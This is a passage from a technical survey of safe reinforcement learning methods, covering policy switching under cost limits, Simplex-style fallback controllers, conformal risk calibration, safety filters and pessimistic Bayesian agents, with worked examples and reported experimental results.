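with a different penalty weight λ_k for each. In the variant built on implicit Q-learning, each policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with a better combined advantage, meaning how far the action beats what is typical in that state. An action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as a typical one. Extraction is cheap compared with learning a Q-function. On one simulated running task, training took about 24 minutes for two policies and 33 for eight. The intermediate policies have no Q-functions of their own, so nobody knows exactly what compromise each one strikes.

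At every step, all K policies propose an action, and the selector applies three rules:

1. Keep each action for which Q^c(s, a) plus the cost so far is no more than κ.
2. Among the actions kept, take the one with the highest Q^r.
3. If no action passes, take the one with the lowest Q^c.

Suppose κ is 10 and three policies make the proposals below.

| Proposal | Estimated future cost | Estimated future reward | Total cost if 4 so far | Total cost if 9.5 so far |
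|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | 20 | 13 | 18.5 |
| Middle | 5 | 14 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Cautious | 1 | 6 | 5 | 10.5 |

If the agent has incurred a cost of 4, the bold action fails the filter. The other two pass, and the agent takes the middle one because 14 is more than 6. If it has already incurred 9.5, no action passes, so the agent takes the cautious one and can expect to finish slightly over the limit.

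Only the filter uses the limit κ, so an operator can change it between or during episodes without retraining. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) contrasts CAPS with methods that build the limit into training.

The two Q-functions are based on different assumptions about the agent's later behaviour. Q^c estimates cost assuming that the agent acts carefully after the current action, so the filter allows bold actions as long as the agent could still finish carefully within the budget. Q^r estimates reward assuming that the agent keeps pursuing it without restraint, which the filter may later prevent. The agent can therefore choose an action that opens up a fast but high-cost route because of rewards it will never be allowed to collect. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by Q^r is a heuristic.

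### What the safety theorem covers

Chemingui and colleagues proved a bound on the cost of any selector that follows these rules, provided that Q^c is exact and that the set includes the policy that truly minimises cost. Let T be the length of the episode and V^c(s) the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve from state s. From step t onwards, the expected cost is at most

max{V^c(s), κ − cost so far} + (T − t)ε.

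The quantity ε measures how much luck can matter in a single step. The same action in the same state may lead to next states with different values of V^c, and ε is the largest such difference anywhere in the environment.

The argument is simplest when nothing is random and ε is zero. If an action passes the filter, a careful policy can finish within the budget from the next state. The cautious policy's proposal will therefore pass at the next step, whatever the other policies propose. The same holds at every later step, so the agent never exceeds κ. If even a careful policy could not have met the limit from the start, the agent takes the course with the lowest cost, which is V^c(s).

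When chance does matter, the filter checks only an average over the possible next states, and the agent may land in one that is worse than this average by up to ε. This can happen at each of the T − t remaining steps, which gives the extra term. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.01 adds as much as 10 to the bound, enough to double a cost limit of 10.

A rare, very costly outcome makes the bound useless. Suppose an action has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an accident that costs 10,000, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 5, so it passes a filter with κ = 10. If no accident happens, the cost so far is still zero, and the same action passes again at the next step. An agent that repeats it for 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of an accident and an expected cost of about 3,900. The theorem still holds, because ε is 10,000 and the bound runs into the millions. The selector records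 only costs already incurred, so a risk that causes no accident leaves the full budget available.

Chemingui and colleagues note that such counterexamples exist but argue that ε is small in most of their test environments, because a good policy can usually recover from a bad step. This argument doesn't apply to catastrophes, from which even a good policy cannot recover.

### Results on 38 tasks

The experiments ran CAPS with two policies on 38 simulated tasks: 21 robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, eight shorter ones with balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots, and nine in a driving simulator. The main comparison used three cost limits for each task, and a method counted as safe if its ratio of cost to limit, averaged over the three limits, was at most 1.

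CAPS was safe on 34 tasks with implicit Q-learning, and on 30 with a variant that combined the soft actor-critic algorithm with imitation of the data. Chemingui and colleagues count the constrained decision transformer as the best rival, safe on 19. It is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as inputs, and it was the only rival that could change its limit without retraining. The paper's table shows that another rival, constraints-penalised Q-learning, stayed within the limits on 20 tasks. But these included all nine driving tasks, where its reward was below zero because it was hardly driving.

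CAPS gave up some reward to stay safe. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its reward averaged 0.36 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.54 for the decision transformer, whose costs averaged 1.66 times the limit. On the driving tasks, both methods scored about 0.35 and kept their average cost within the limit. CAPS earned the highest reward of any safe method on 18 of the 38 tasks, but a few of its successes mean little. For example, in two tasks where a simulated car had to reach buttons, it was safe but its reward was slightly below zero.

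The number of safe tasks fell as the limits tightened. The first limit in each row applies to Safety-Gymnasium and the second to the other tasks.

| Cost limits | CAPS, implicit Q-learning | CAPS, soft actor-critic | Constrained decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 and 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 and 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 and 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 and 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
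| 80 and 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Most of the failures under the tightest limits came from the cautious policy rather than the selector. When Chemingui and colleagues ran the cautious policy on its own, it broke the tightest limit on 16 of the 20 tasks where CAPS with implicit Q-learning had broken it, so on those tasks the selector had no safe policy to choose. In one task, where a drone had to fly down a corridor, the policy trained only to minimise cost incurred an average cost of 72, while the policy trained only for reward incurred 32. The theorem assumes that the set contains the policy with the lowest possible cost, and offline training had not produced one.

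CAPS gives all its policies a shared network body, with a separate output layer for each. In the soft actor-critic variant, replacing separate networks with a shared body raised average reward from 0.00 to 0.37 on Safety-Gymnasium and from −0.04 to 0.31 on the driving tasks. The cautious policy earned more on 34 of the 38 tasks when it shared a body with the bold one, because it learned features that were useful for the task. With implicit Q-learning, sharing made little difference.

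Sharing a network also made the cautious policy less cautious. On the harder of two tasks in which a car drives in circles, the cautious soft actor-critic policy incurred no cost when it had its own network and a cost of 176 per episode when it shared one. With the shared network, CAPS averaged about five times the cost limit on that task. Over all 38 tasks, the shared version was safe on 30 and the version with separate networks was safe on 33, although mostly because it achieved very little. A designer who has to meet a strict limit might do better to train the cautious policy separately and have the others share a network body.

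In another experiment, Chemingui and colleagues replaced both of the selector's Q-functions with estimates from off-policy evaluation, which uses the dataset to estimate the reward and cost each policy in the set would accumulate if the agent kept following it. This made the selector far too cautious. The new cost estimates often put every proposal over the limit, so the agent fell back on the least costly action, and reward on a simpler car-circling task fell from 0.69 to 0.18. Replacing only the reward estimates did little harm. The selector uses reward estimates only to rank the proposals, but it compares cost estimates with a fixed limit, so an error in their overall level can change the decision.

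They attribute the over-caution to estimation errors, but some of it would probably remain even with perfect estimates, because the two methods estimate different things. On the simpler car-circling task, the bold policy incurs a cost of about 93 over a full episode, and the limits were 10, 20 and 40. An accurate estimate of the cost of following that policy to the end would rule it out at the start. Q^c gives the bold action a lower estimated cost because it assumes that the agent will be bold for one step and careful afterwards.

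Other methods are still often compared with CAPS. *Beyond Hard Constraints*, which gives a policy its remaining budget, used it as one of four baselines in 2026.

### How many policies a set needs

CAPS did nearly as well with two policies, one trained only to maximize reward and one only to minimize cost, as with larger sets. With implicit Q-learning, it was safe on 34 tasks with two policies, 35 with four and 32 with eight. With soft actor-critic, it was safe on 30, 32 and 33. Each result comes from three training runs, so differences this small could be chance. Using eight policies also did not increase reward overall. With implicit Q-learning, average reward on the driving tasks fell from 0.36 with two policies to 0.30 with eight.

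One explanation is that switching at every step already produces intermediate behaviour. If an agent is bold until its budget runs low and then turns cautious, its reward and cost will fall between the two extremes, and the operator can adjust the balance through κ. A third policy helps only if it proposes an action that neither of the others would, such as slowing down when one would brake hard and the other would drive on. The extra policies in CAPS may have been too similar to do this. Under the published formula, a set of four adds penalty weights of about 0.7 and 1.3, and a set of eight adds six weights between 0.3 and 1.7.

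Larger sets also give the selector more chances to make the usual error of offline learning, which is to favour actions whose reward it overestimates or whose cost it underestimates. This may be why eight policies exceeded the limit on a few tasks where two did not.

A follow-up, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in training. It trained a single policy for a known limit while switching the penalty weight λ among K fixed values. A bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated trials which option to choose, picked the value for each short stretch of training. Two values were enough to match or beat existing methods, and using more than five added little. This is probably because the penalised reward changes in proportion to λ, so alternating equally between weights of 0 and 4 has much the same effect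 as a steady weight of 2.

In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) built three policies with different goals for humanoid robots that perform flips. The first completes the flip. The second abandons it and tries to land the robot on its feet. The third accepts a fall but protects the head and hands. In simulation, with disturbances at four times their normal scale, the first policy completed the flip 15% of the time, and the robot's head hit something in 62% of attempts. The second kept the robot upright 62% of the time, and the third kept its head clear 96% of the time.

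Their selector runs 50 times a second and uses two networks. One estimates the probability that the flip policy will avoid a fall over the next few moments, and the other estimates the same for the landing policy. The robot continues the flip while the first estimate is above 0.2. If that estimate drops, the robot tries to land when the second is above 0.87 and otherwise falls protectively. Unlike CAPS, the selector never returns to a bolder policy during the same flip. Ju and colleagues set the 0.2 threshold so that the selector would interrupt no more than 1% of flips that were going well. Training each network on states like those in which the robot would use it had more effect on the selector's decisions than the network's design, its memory and the choice of sensors combined.

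They also tested whether a single network could replace the three-policy system. They trained one policy on the flip reward minus λ times the damage to head, hands and joints, and trained other networks to imitate a perfect selector, which tried out every policy in simulation before choosing. The three-policy system beat the best of these networks on both task success and impact to the head. This is more direct evidence for keeping separate policies than the CAPS results are, because the comparison used the same robot, motion and reward terms.

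The middle policy is probably worth including here, because a robot cannot produce a controlled landing by alternating between finishing a flip and curling up for a fall. A drone, by contrast, can fly at a moderate pace by alternating between fast and slow flight. A designer first needs a cautious policy that really is safe, and then any behaviour that switching between the existing policies cannot imitate; beyond that, more values of λ add little.

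### Choosing once per episode

A selector can also choose a policy at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. It then cannot change policies when something goes wrong partway through, but its results are easier to predict. If it uses one policy in 30% of episodes and another in the rest, its expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of those of the two policies. Switching at every step can produce behaviour that neither policy shows on its own, and nobody has measured the cost of that behaviour.

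Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, select among learners that are still in training. An expert supplies several restrictions on which actions are allowed in each state. A tutoring system, for instance, might set only problems that involve at most one new skill. Each restriction defines a learner that may act only within it, and one learner can be unrestricted. Before each episode the selector picks the learner with the highest value of

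average return so far + bonus,

where the bonus shrinks each time the selector uses that learner. A learner that has averaged 10 over many episodes, with a bonus of 0.5, loses to one that has averaged 9 over a few, with a bonus of 2. All the learners can train on the resulting data. The selector drops a learner when its estimates have settled, another learner has a higher average return and a less restricted learner is still available.

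In simulations of film recommendation, tutoring, HIV treatment and a lunar lander, this method found a good policy faster than the methods it was compared with. Mu and colleagues stress that their restrictions are meant to speed up learning, not to ensure safety. The same selector would be a poor choice for safety, because it compares learners by reward alone and discards a restricted learner only when a less restricted one remains. If the restrictions were meant to prevent harm and lowered the reward, the selector would tend to keep reckless learners over cautious ones. A safe version would have to monitor harm as well as reward, and could not run a policy freely just to find out how much harm it does.

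*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) provides such a version for an agent that trains on many simulated tasks and then faces a new one in the real world. In the paper's main example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal but sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. The best route is a short one between two danger zones if this happens rarely, and a longer one around the edge if it happens often. The robot does not know in advance how often it will happen.

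During training, the method collects simulated tasks until almost any new task will closely resemble one of them. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each task to form the policy set, and records the reward and cost each policy should produce. It also learns one safe policy that satisfies the constraints on every task.

In the real world, the selector starts with the candidate that has the highest predicted reward. For each episode, it runs the candidate with probability α, initially zero, and the safe policy otherwise. If average reward or cost strays too far from the prediction, the new task must differ from the one the candidate was trained for, so the selector discards the candidate and moves on to the next. If the averages continue to match the predictions, it raises α in stages until the candidate runs in almost every episode.

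When the selector first increases α, it has to allow for the highest possible cost of the untested policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy's average cost is 2, and the untested policy could cost as much as 100. If α is 8%, the expected cost could be as high as 2 + 0.08 × 98, or just under 10. A safe policy with a lower average cost leaves room for a larger α, so the selector can test the alternatives faster.

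Ni and Kamgarpour proved that, with high probability, every mixture the selector runs satisfies the constraint. They also proved that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm could succeed with substantially fewer trials. But the constraint again limits only expected cost, and nothing restrains a candidate during the episodes for which the selector draws it. In the example, about one episode in twelve could therefore have a cost of 100.

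Testing is also slow, because the margin within which results must match the predictions narrows only with the square root of the number of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, a return cannot exceed 10. If 10,000 episodes are planned and δ is 0.05, the theorem's margin for sampling error is still 5.2 after 100 episodes and about 1 after 2,500. If the possible tasks vary in many ways and are all equally likely, the set of candidates has to be so large that prior training hardly helps.

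In the grid experiment, all the methods compared stayed within the constraint on ten test tasks. While learning, Ni and Kamgarpour's method lost about half as much reward as the best of the others. The safe policy was easy to find because the tasks differed only in how often moves went astray, and a policy that is safe with the least reliable moves is also safe with more reliable ones. Few real problems can be ordered this way. The proof assumes that a single policy can satisfy the constraints on every task by a margin, and that the new task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

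## A task policy held in check by a trusted safe policy

The cautious policy in constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) sometimes exceeded the cost limit even when used alone. An older approach starts with a fallback policy that people already have good reason to trust, and lets a more capable task policy act only as far as a check allows. Safety then depends only on the fallback policy and the check, which can both be much simpler than the task policy.

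### The Simplex design

Engineers devised the Simplex design to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system runs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not be able to do the same job, so a rover's safe controller may do little more than brake. One reason to make them different, given in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), is that duplicates of a learned component can share its faults and fail together, while a different algorithm or sensor is less likely to fail at the same time.

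The monitor's test relies on a recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback policy can keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calculates this region for a simulated rover. A rover at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, that is 0.2 metres. With a safety distance and an allowance for gaps between sensors, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away. At half that speed, 0.26 metres is enough. Before the task policy's action takes effect, the monitor simulates the next tenth of a second. If the rover would still be in the recoverable region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy brakes. Every permitted action therefore leaves the rover able to stop safely, however poor the task policy is.

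In the original design, the fallback policy kept control until someone manually re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues' 2019 neural version returned control automatically, but only once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which prevented rapid switching. It also retrained the task policy while the fallback policy drove. The task policy kept proposing actions, a simulator computed where each would lead, and any that left the recoverable region received a penalty of 20,000. In 10,000 runs the fallback policy took over 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the retrained task policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached its target in 970, up from 865.

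### Calibrating on the safe policy's records

The rover's monitor needs a model that predicts the next state correctly. Nobody has a model that can correctly predict whether a newly designed molecule can be made, or whether a language model's answer to a medical question is true. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of what happened when a safe policy acted. The user sets a risk tolerance α, such as 5% of designed molecules being impossible to make, and the method calculates how far the task policy may depart from the safe one.

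It does this by capping each action's probability. In situation x, the combined policy takes action a with a probability proportional to

min(π_task(a|x), β π_safe(a|x)).

Suppose the safe policy proposes molecules A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and the task policy proposes them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. If β is 2, each of the task policy's probabilities is capped at twice the safe policy's, which gives 10%, 38% and 2%. These rescale to 20%, 76% and 4%. C, the task policy's most likely proposal, falls from 50% to 4% because the safe policy rarely proposes it. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large β reproduces the task policy. The program can sample from the capped policy by rejecting some of the task policy's proposals, in this case 96% of those for C and 5% of those for B, so changing β requires no retraining.

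To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's records. If the capped policy would take an action three times as often as the safe policy did, each record of that action counts three times. The method then adds an imaginary record for the next action, with the worst possible loss B and the largest weight that action could have. The estimated risk must satisfy

Σ wᵢlᵢ + w_max B ≤ α,

where lᵢ is the loss in record i and the weights add up to 1. Take the case where β is so small that the capped policy equals the safe one and all weights are equal. With five violations in 99 records and B equal to 1, the estimate is 6/100, or 6%. With nine records and no violations it is 10%, so even a perfect record of that length cannot support a tolerance of 5%.

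The search starts at the smallest β, increases β until the estimated risk first exceeds α, and keeps the last value that passed. Testing every value and choosing the largest that looked safe would favour values whose risk the records happen to understate.

Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With α at 0.2, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The proof assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that losses have a known upper bound, and that every policy gives some probability to every action the others might take. The situations the agent meets must also keep coming from the same distribution. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the program approximates them, and the theorem doesn't strictly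 cover the approximation. Its promise is also an average over situations, which says little about whether a particular answer is safe for a particular patient.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic imitation of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method held the rate near the chosen tolerance, and with α above 0.6 the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, under an artificial constraint and a tolerance of 0.2. It stayed within the tolerance, and its predictions were sometimes more accurate than the unconstrained version's. The medical experiment tested a related technique, which removes doubtful claims from answers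 rather than controlling a policy. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target at every level tested. In the policy experiments, a violation wasted an attempt at most, so these experiments are good evidence that the calibration works but weak evidence about tolerances of one in a million, which would require at least a million records.

### Exploring from a safe policy

Conformal policy control scores each action separately, so it suits an answer or a molecule better than a drive, in which an action can lead to a crash many steps later. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with sequences of actions. Their algorithm, SOOPER, begins with a safe policy trained in a simulator or on old data, and learns a better one by acting in the real environment. At step t, the task policy's action a goes ahead only if

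cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < κ,

where κ is the cost limit, γ the discount factor and Q a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking a and then following the safe policy. CAPS uses a similar test, but relies on a least-cost policy that nobody has shown to be safe.

An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost wherever the networks' predictions differ. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the networks predict a further cost of 3. If we ignore the discount, a penalty of 4 brings the total to 11, so the safe policy takes over. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 1, the total is 8, so the same action goes ahead.

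The task policy trains on simulated runs inside the learned model, where its mistakes harm nobody. Whenever the rule would call the safe policy, the run ends and the task policy receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. The task policy therefore learns to avoid a handover only where it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that would reduce the surcharge.

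Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also proved that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. Both proofs assume that the environment changes smoothly with state and action, within known bounds, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. The starting policy must keep the expected cost within the limit under every model that fits the prior knowledge.

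In simulation, safe policies were trained on five tasks under slightly wrong dynamics, and training then continued under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. However, the costs are averages over batches of 128 runs, so they might not reveal a rare disaster. SOOPER also worked when it controlled a pole on a cart from camera images, and when the safe policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

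The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions a second, and both steering and position measurements were delayed. The safe policy came from a simulator and took a conservative route. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout learning. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test, because the real car differed from its simulator in ways nobody had designed.

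### Moving the switching threshold

SOOPER depends on good uncertainty estimates from the start. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, correct the check while the agent acts. Their simulated cars learn from camera images to predict a safety value for each action. It is roughly the closest the car will come to an obstacle if it takes that action and then drives as safely as it can. An ordinary filter of this kind switches to the safe policy when the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. Theirs lets the task policy act only if

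Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)l,

where Q is now the predicted safety value, ε is the value the car should keep above and l is its current distance from the nearest obstacle. The margin q comes from the filter's own mistakes. After each step, the filter compares its prediction with a new estimate based on the latest image and records any overestimate. It sets q so that only a fraction αₜ of past overestimates were larger.

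That fraction also changes at each step. With a target error rate of 0.2 and the step size of 0.05 used in the car experiment, each overestimate larger than q lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to raise q, and each step without one raises αₜ by 0.01. After enough errors, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over regardless of the prediction. In the long run, errors make up 20% of steps. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the theorem allows the error rate to differ from the target by up to 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak at the beginning of a drive.

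In the easier experiment, a task policy steered a car straight toward its goal and ignored two obstacles. In runs of about 600 steps, the car was below the required safety value for an average of 1.2 steps with the fixed threshold and none with the moving threshold. When random disturbances to speed, steering or both made the learned predictions unreliable, these figures rose to between 3.4 and 4.8 steps with the fixed threshold and between 1.7 and 2.4 with the moving one. The car always reached its goals. In a harder task from Safety-Gymnasium, a car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible among fixed and movable obstacles.

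| Rule for switching to the safe policy | Steps with a safety value below zero | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Moving threshold, target error rate 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Moving threshold, target error rate 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Moving threshold, target error rate 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

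Most of the loss in task success came from having a safe policy take over at all, and little came from changing the threshold. But in both experiments, Huriot and colleagues counted steps as unsafe based on the learned safety value, which also determines when the filter switches policies. They did not report how often the cars actually hit obstacles.

### Blending the two policies

Switching also interferes with learning. When the safe policy replaces an action, the result no longer depends on what the task policy proposed, so the task policy gets little information about how to improve. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid this by blending the two actions:

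a = (1 − w)a_task + w a_safe.

The weight w depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

w = (e^{p(1−m)} − 1)/(eᵖ − 1).

At the boundary, the safe policy's weight w is 1, so it has full control. The agent learns the sharpness p along with the task policy. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5, so a higher p lets the task policy keep most of its control until the agent is closer to the boundary. Blending also reduces the random variation in actions that the agent uses to explore. When w is 0.5, the variance of its actions is a quarter of what it would be without blending.

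Cao and colleagues compared this method, AutoSafe, with Simplex switching on four simulated tasks, using the same kind of safe policy and monitor. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Task | Simplex: return | Simplex: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
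| Flying a drone to a goal | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The drone result is the only decisive one. The difference for the walking robot is small compared with the variation between runs, and Simplex did slightly better on glucose. A separate experiment supports the explanation about learning. Cao and colleagues set the cart's target position 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the one the safe policy steered it to. With hard switching, the safe policy's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and the errors in the agent's value estimates rose sharply, whereas with blending, the weight on the safe policy kept falling. The method also trained a physical cart and pole safely in three runs.

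AutoSafe may average two good actions into a bad one, as may the blends compared with constraint-conditioned policy optimization. For example, if one policy would pass a tree on the left and the other on the right, the blended action could drive into it. The safe policy takes full control at the boundary, which gives some protection, but the blended actions before that point are not guaranteed to be safe.

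### Running the policy without its filter

All these checks are safety filters, programs that let an action through, alter it or replace it. Designers may want to remove the filter after training, because it takes computing time and may need information that the robot lacks. Agents trained this way have performed poorly without the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a room with obstacles while a filter corrected its moves. The agent succeeded in 98.8% of test rooms with the filter and 38.7% without it. An agent trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots with a filter and a standard algorithm. After they removed the filter, robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

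Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the learner credits an unsafe proposal, such as driving into a wall, with the good result of the safe action that replaced it. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to escape from one.

Penalising proposals that the filter has to correct helps with the false credit. When Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in 2019, those that learned from replaced actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those that received a penalty never did. After Yang and colleagues added a similar penalty, their agent succeeded in 92.7% of rooms without the filter. The size of the penalty matters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained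 a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum possible return of 250. With a penalty weight of 1 on corrections, the drone's return fell from 214 to 31 when they removed the filter. With a weight of 10, its return was 211 with or without the filter, but it still broke its constraints without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues also supplied the missing near-collisions by generating artificial states in which robots were close to obstacles or each other. They trained the policy to imitate the filter's output in these states, but learned values only from actions the robots had taken. The resulting policies, which relied on local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. In the hardest setting, learning from real actions alone led to collisions in 8% of episodes, while imitation alone led to none, so imitation prevented most of the collisions. With 16 robots instead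 of three, the full method had collisions in 7% of episodes and imitation alone in 2%. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. The paper's proof limits the probability of a collision only if the artificial states adequately cover those the robots will encounter.

The alternative is to leave the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and running an agent with the same filter does not lower its long-run performance below that of the best safe policy, provided that the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the task policy learns strategies that avoid needless corrections. Adding a filter only after training is less effective. A drone that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without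 a filter scored 222 on its own and 200 when a filter corrected it. Unless speed or missing information rules it out, a designer should train with the filter, keep it on, and test the policy and filter together.

### When the safe policy is missing, unreliable or late

A rover that can stop has an obvious safe policy, but many systems do not. Prinster and colleagues' theorem works with any existing policy, even one that picks actions at random, if the user accepts its risk. However, it cannot guarantee a lower risk than that of the starting policy. If the best available treatment harms one patient in ten, the tolerance cannot be lower than 10%. Wendl and colleagues instead train a pessimistic policy in a simulator or on old data. This worked for the race car, but offline training did not always give CAPS a safe policy.

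A policy may also be safe only in the states where someone has checked it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a Simplex switch is limited by how well its designers have described the recoverable region. The safety of Phan and colleagues' rover, for instance, depended on no obstacle protruding more than a centimetre into the gap between two sensors. SOOPER handles this problem best. It estimates the safety cost of following the safe policy from the state the agent is about to enter, and adds a penalty if that state is unfamiliar, so the agent tends to turn back before reaching it. Huriot and colleagues' filter hands over to the safe policy more readily when its predictions fail, but they acknowledge that this learned policy has no certificate. It may do no better than the task policy in a state unlike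 any in its training data.

A sound safe policy cannot prevent harm if it takes over too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the backup controller to start before the system leaves the region in which that controller can keep it safe. This can be hard. In Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, the safe policy can switch off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already given, so the monitor has to simulate the effect of a dose before allowing it. AutoSafe gives the safe policy some influence early, and on the cart the safe policy's weight rose mainly once the margin had fallen below about 0.3. An earlier handover reduces task success, and Cao and colleagues found that a later one allowed more violations. A moving threshold helps least here because it becomes stricter only after a prediction has failed, and with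 insulin the first failure may be an overdose.

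## Acting for the worst case among the ensemble's members

A safety check that relies on one model of the world fails when that model is wrong. An agent that keeps several models can prepare for this. It works out how well each policy would do under each model, then chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

maximise over π: min V_ν^π, with ν ranging over M,

where M is the set of plausible models and V_ν^π is the expected return of policy π if model ν is correct. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same rule and gives a reason not to average over the models instead. If all the agent's models may be wrong, or if the environment reacts to the agent's policy, the policy with the best average may do badly in the real world.

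The agent's behaviour then depends on which models count as plausible. If every imaginable model counts, any action might be disastrous and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Wendl and colleagues, whose race car learned from a safe starting policy, include every model whose predictions lie within a chosen multiple of the estimated uncertainty. For example, if the main prediction for the car's speed is 2 metres per second, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the multiple is 2, then models that predict between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second count as plausible.

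Older robust methods also take the worst case within a margin of error, but they assume the margin holds in every state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent could learn this only by visiting the failure states it is meant to avoid.

### The pessimistic Bayesian agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses its plausible models by how much weight it gives them. It starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a prior weight. A world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far, so the agent doesn't need to see any state more than once. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

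The agent then takes the models in order of weight until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic it is. Calling this set M_β, it follows the policy

π_β = argmax_π min V_ν^π, with ν ranging over M_β.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ keeps values in the same range. One example is a delivery robot that can cross a frozen pond or go round it.

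| World-model | Belief | Value of crossing | Value of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Thick ice with slippery patches | 22% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Thin ice | 8% | 0 | 0.50 |

On average, crossing is worth 0.77 and going round 0.58, so an ordinary agent crosses. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent also crosses, because the first two models cover 92% of its belief and their worst value for crossing is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for going round. With β at 0.95, it must also include the thin-ice model. The worst values are then 0 for crossing and 0.50 for going round, so it goes round.

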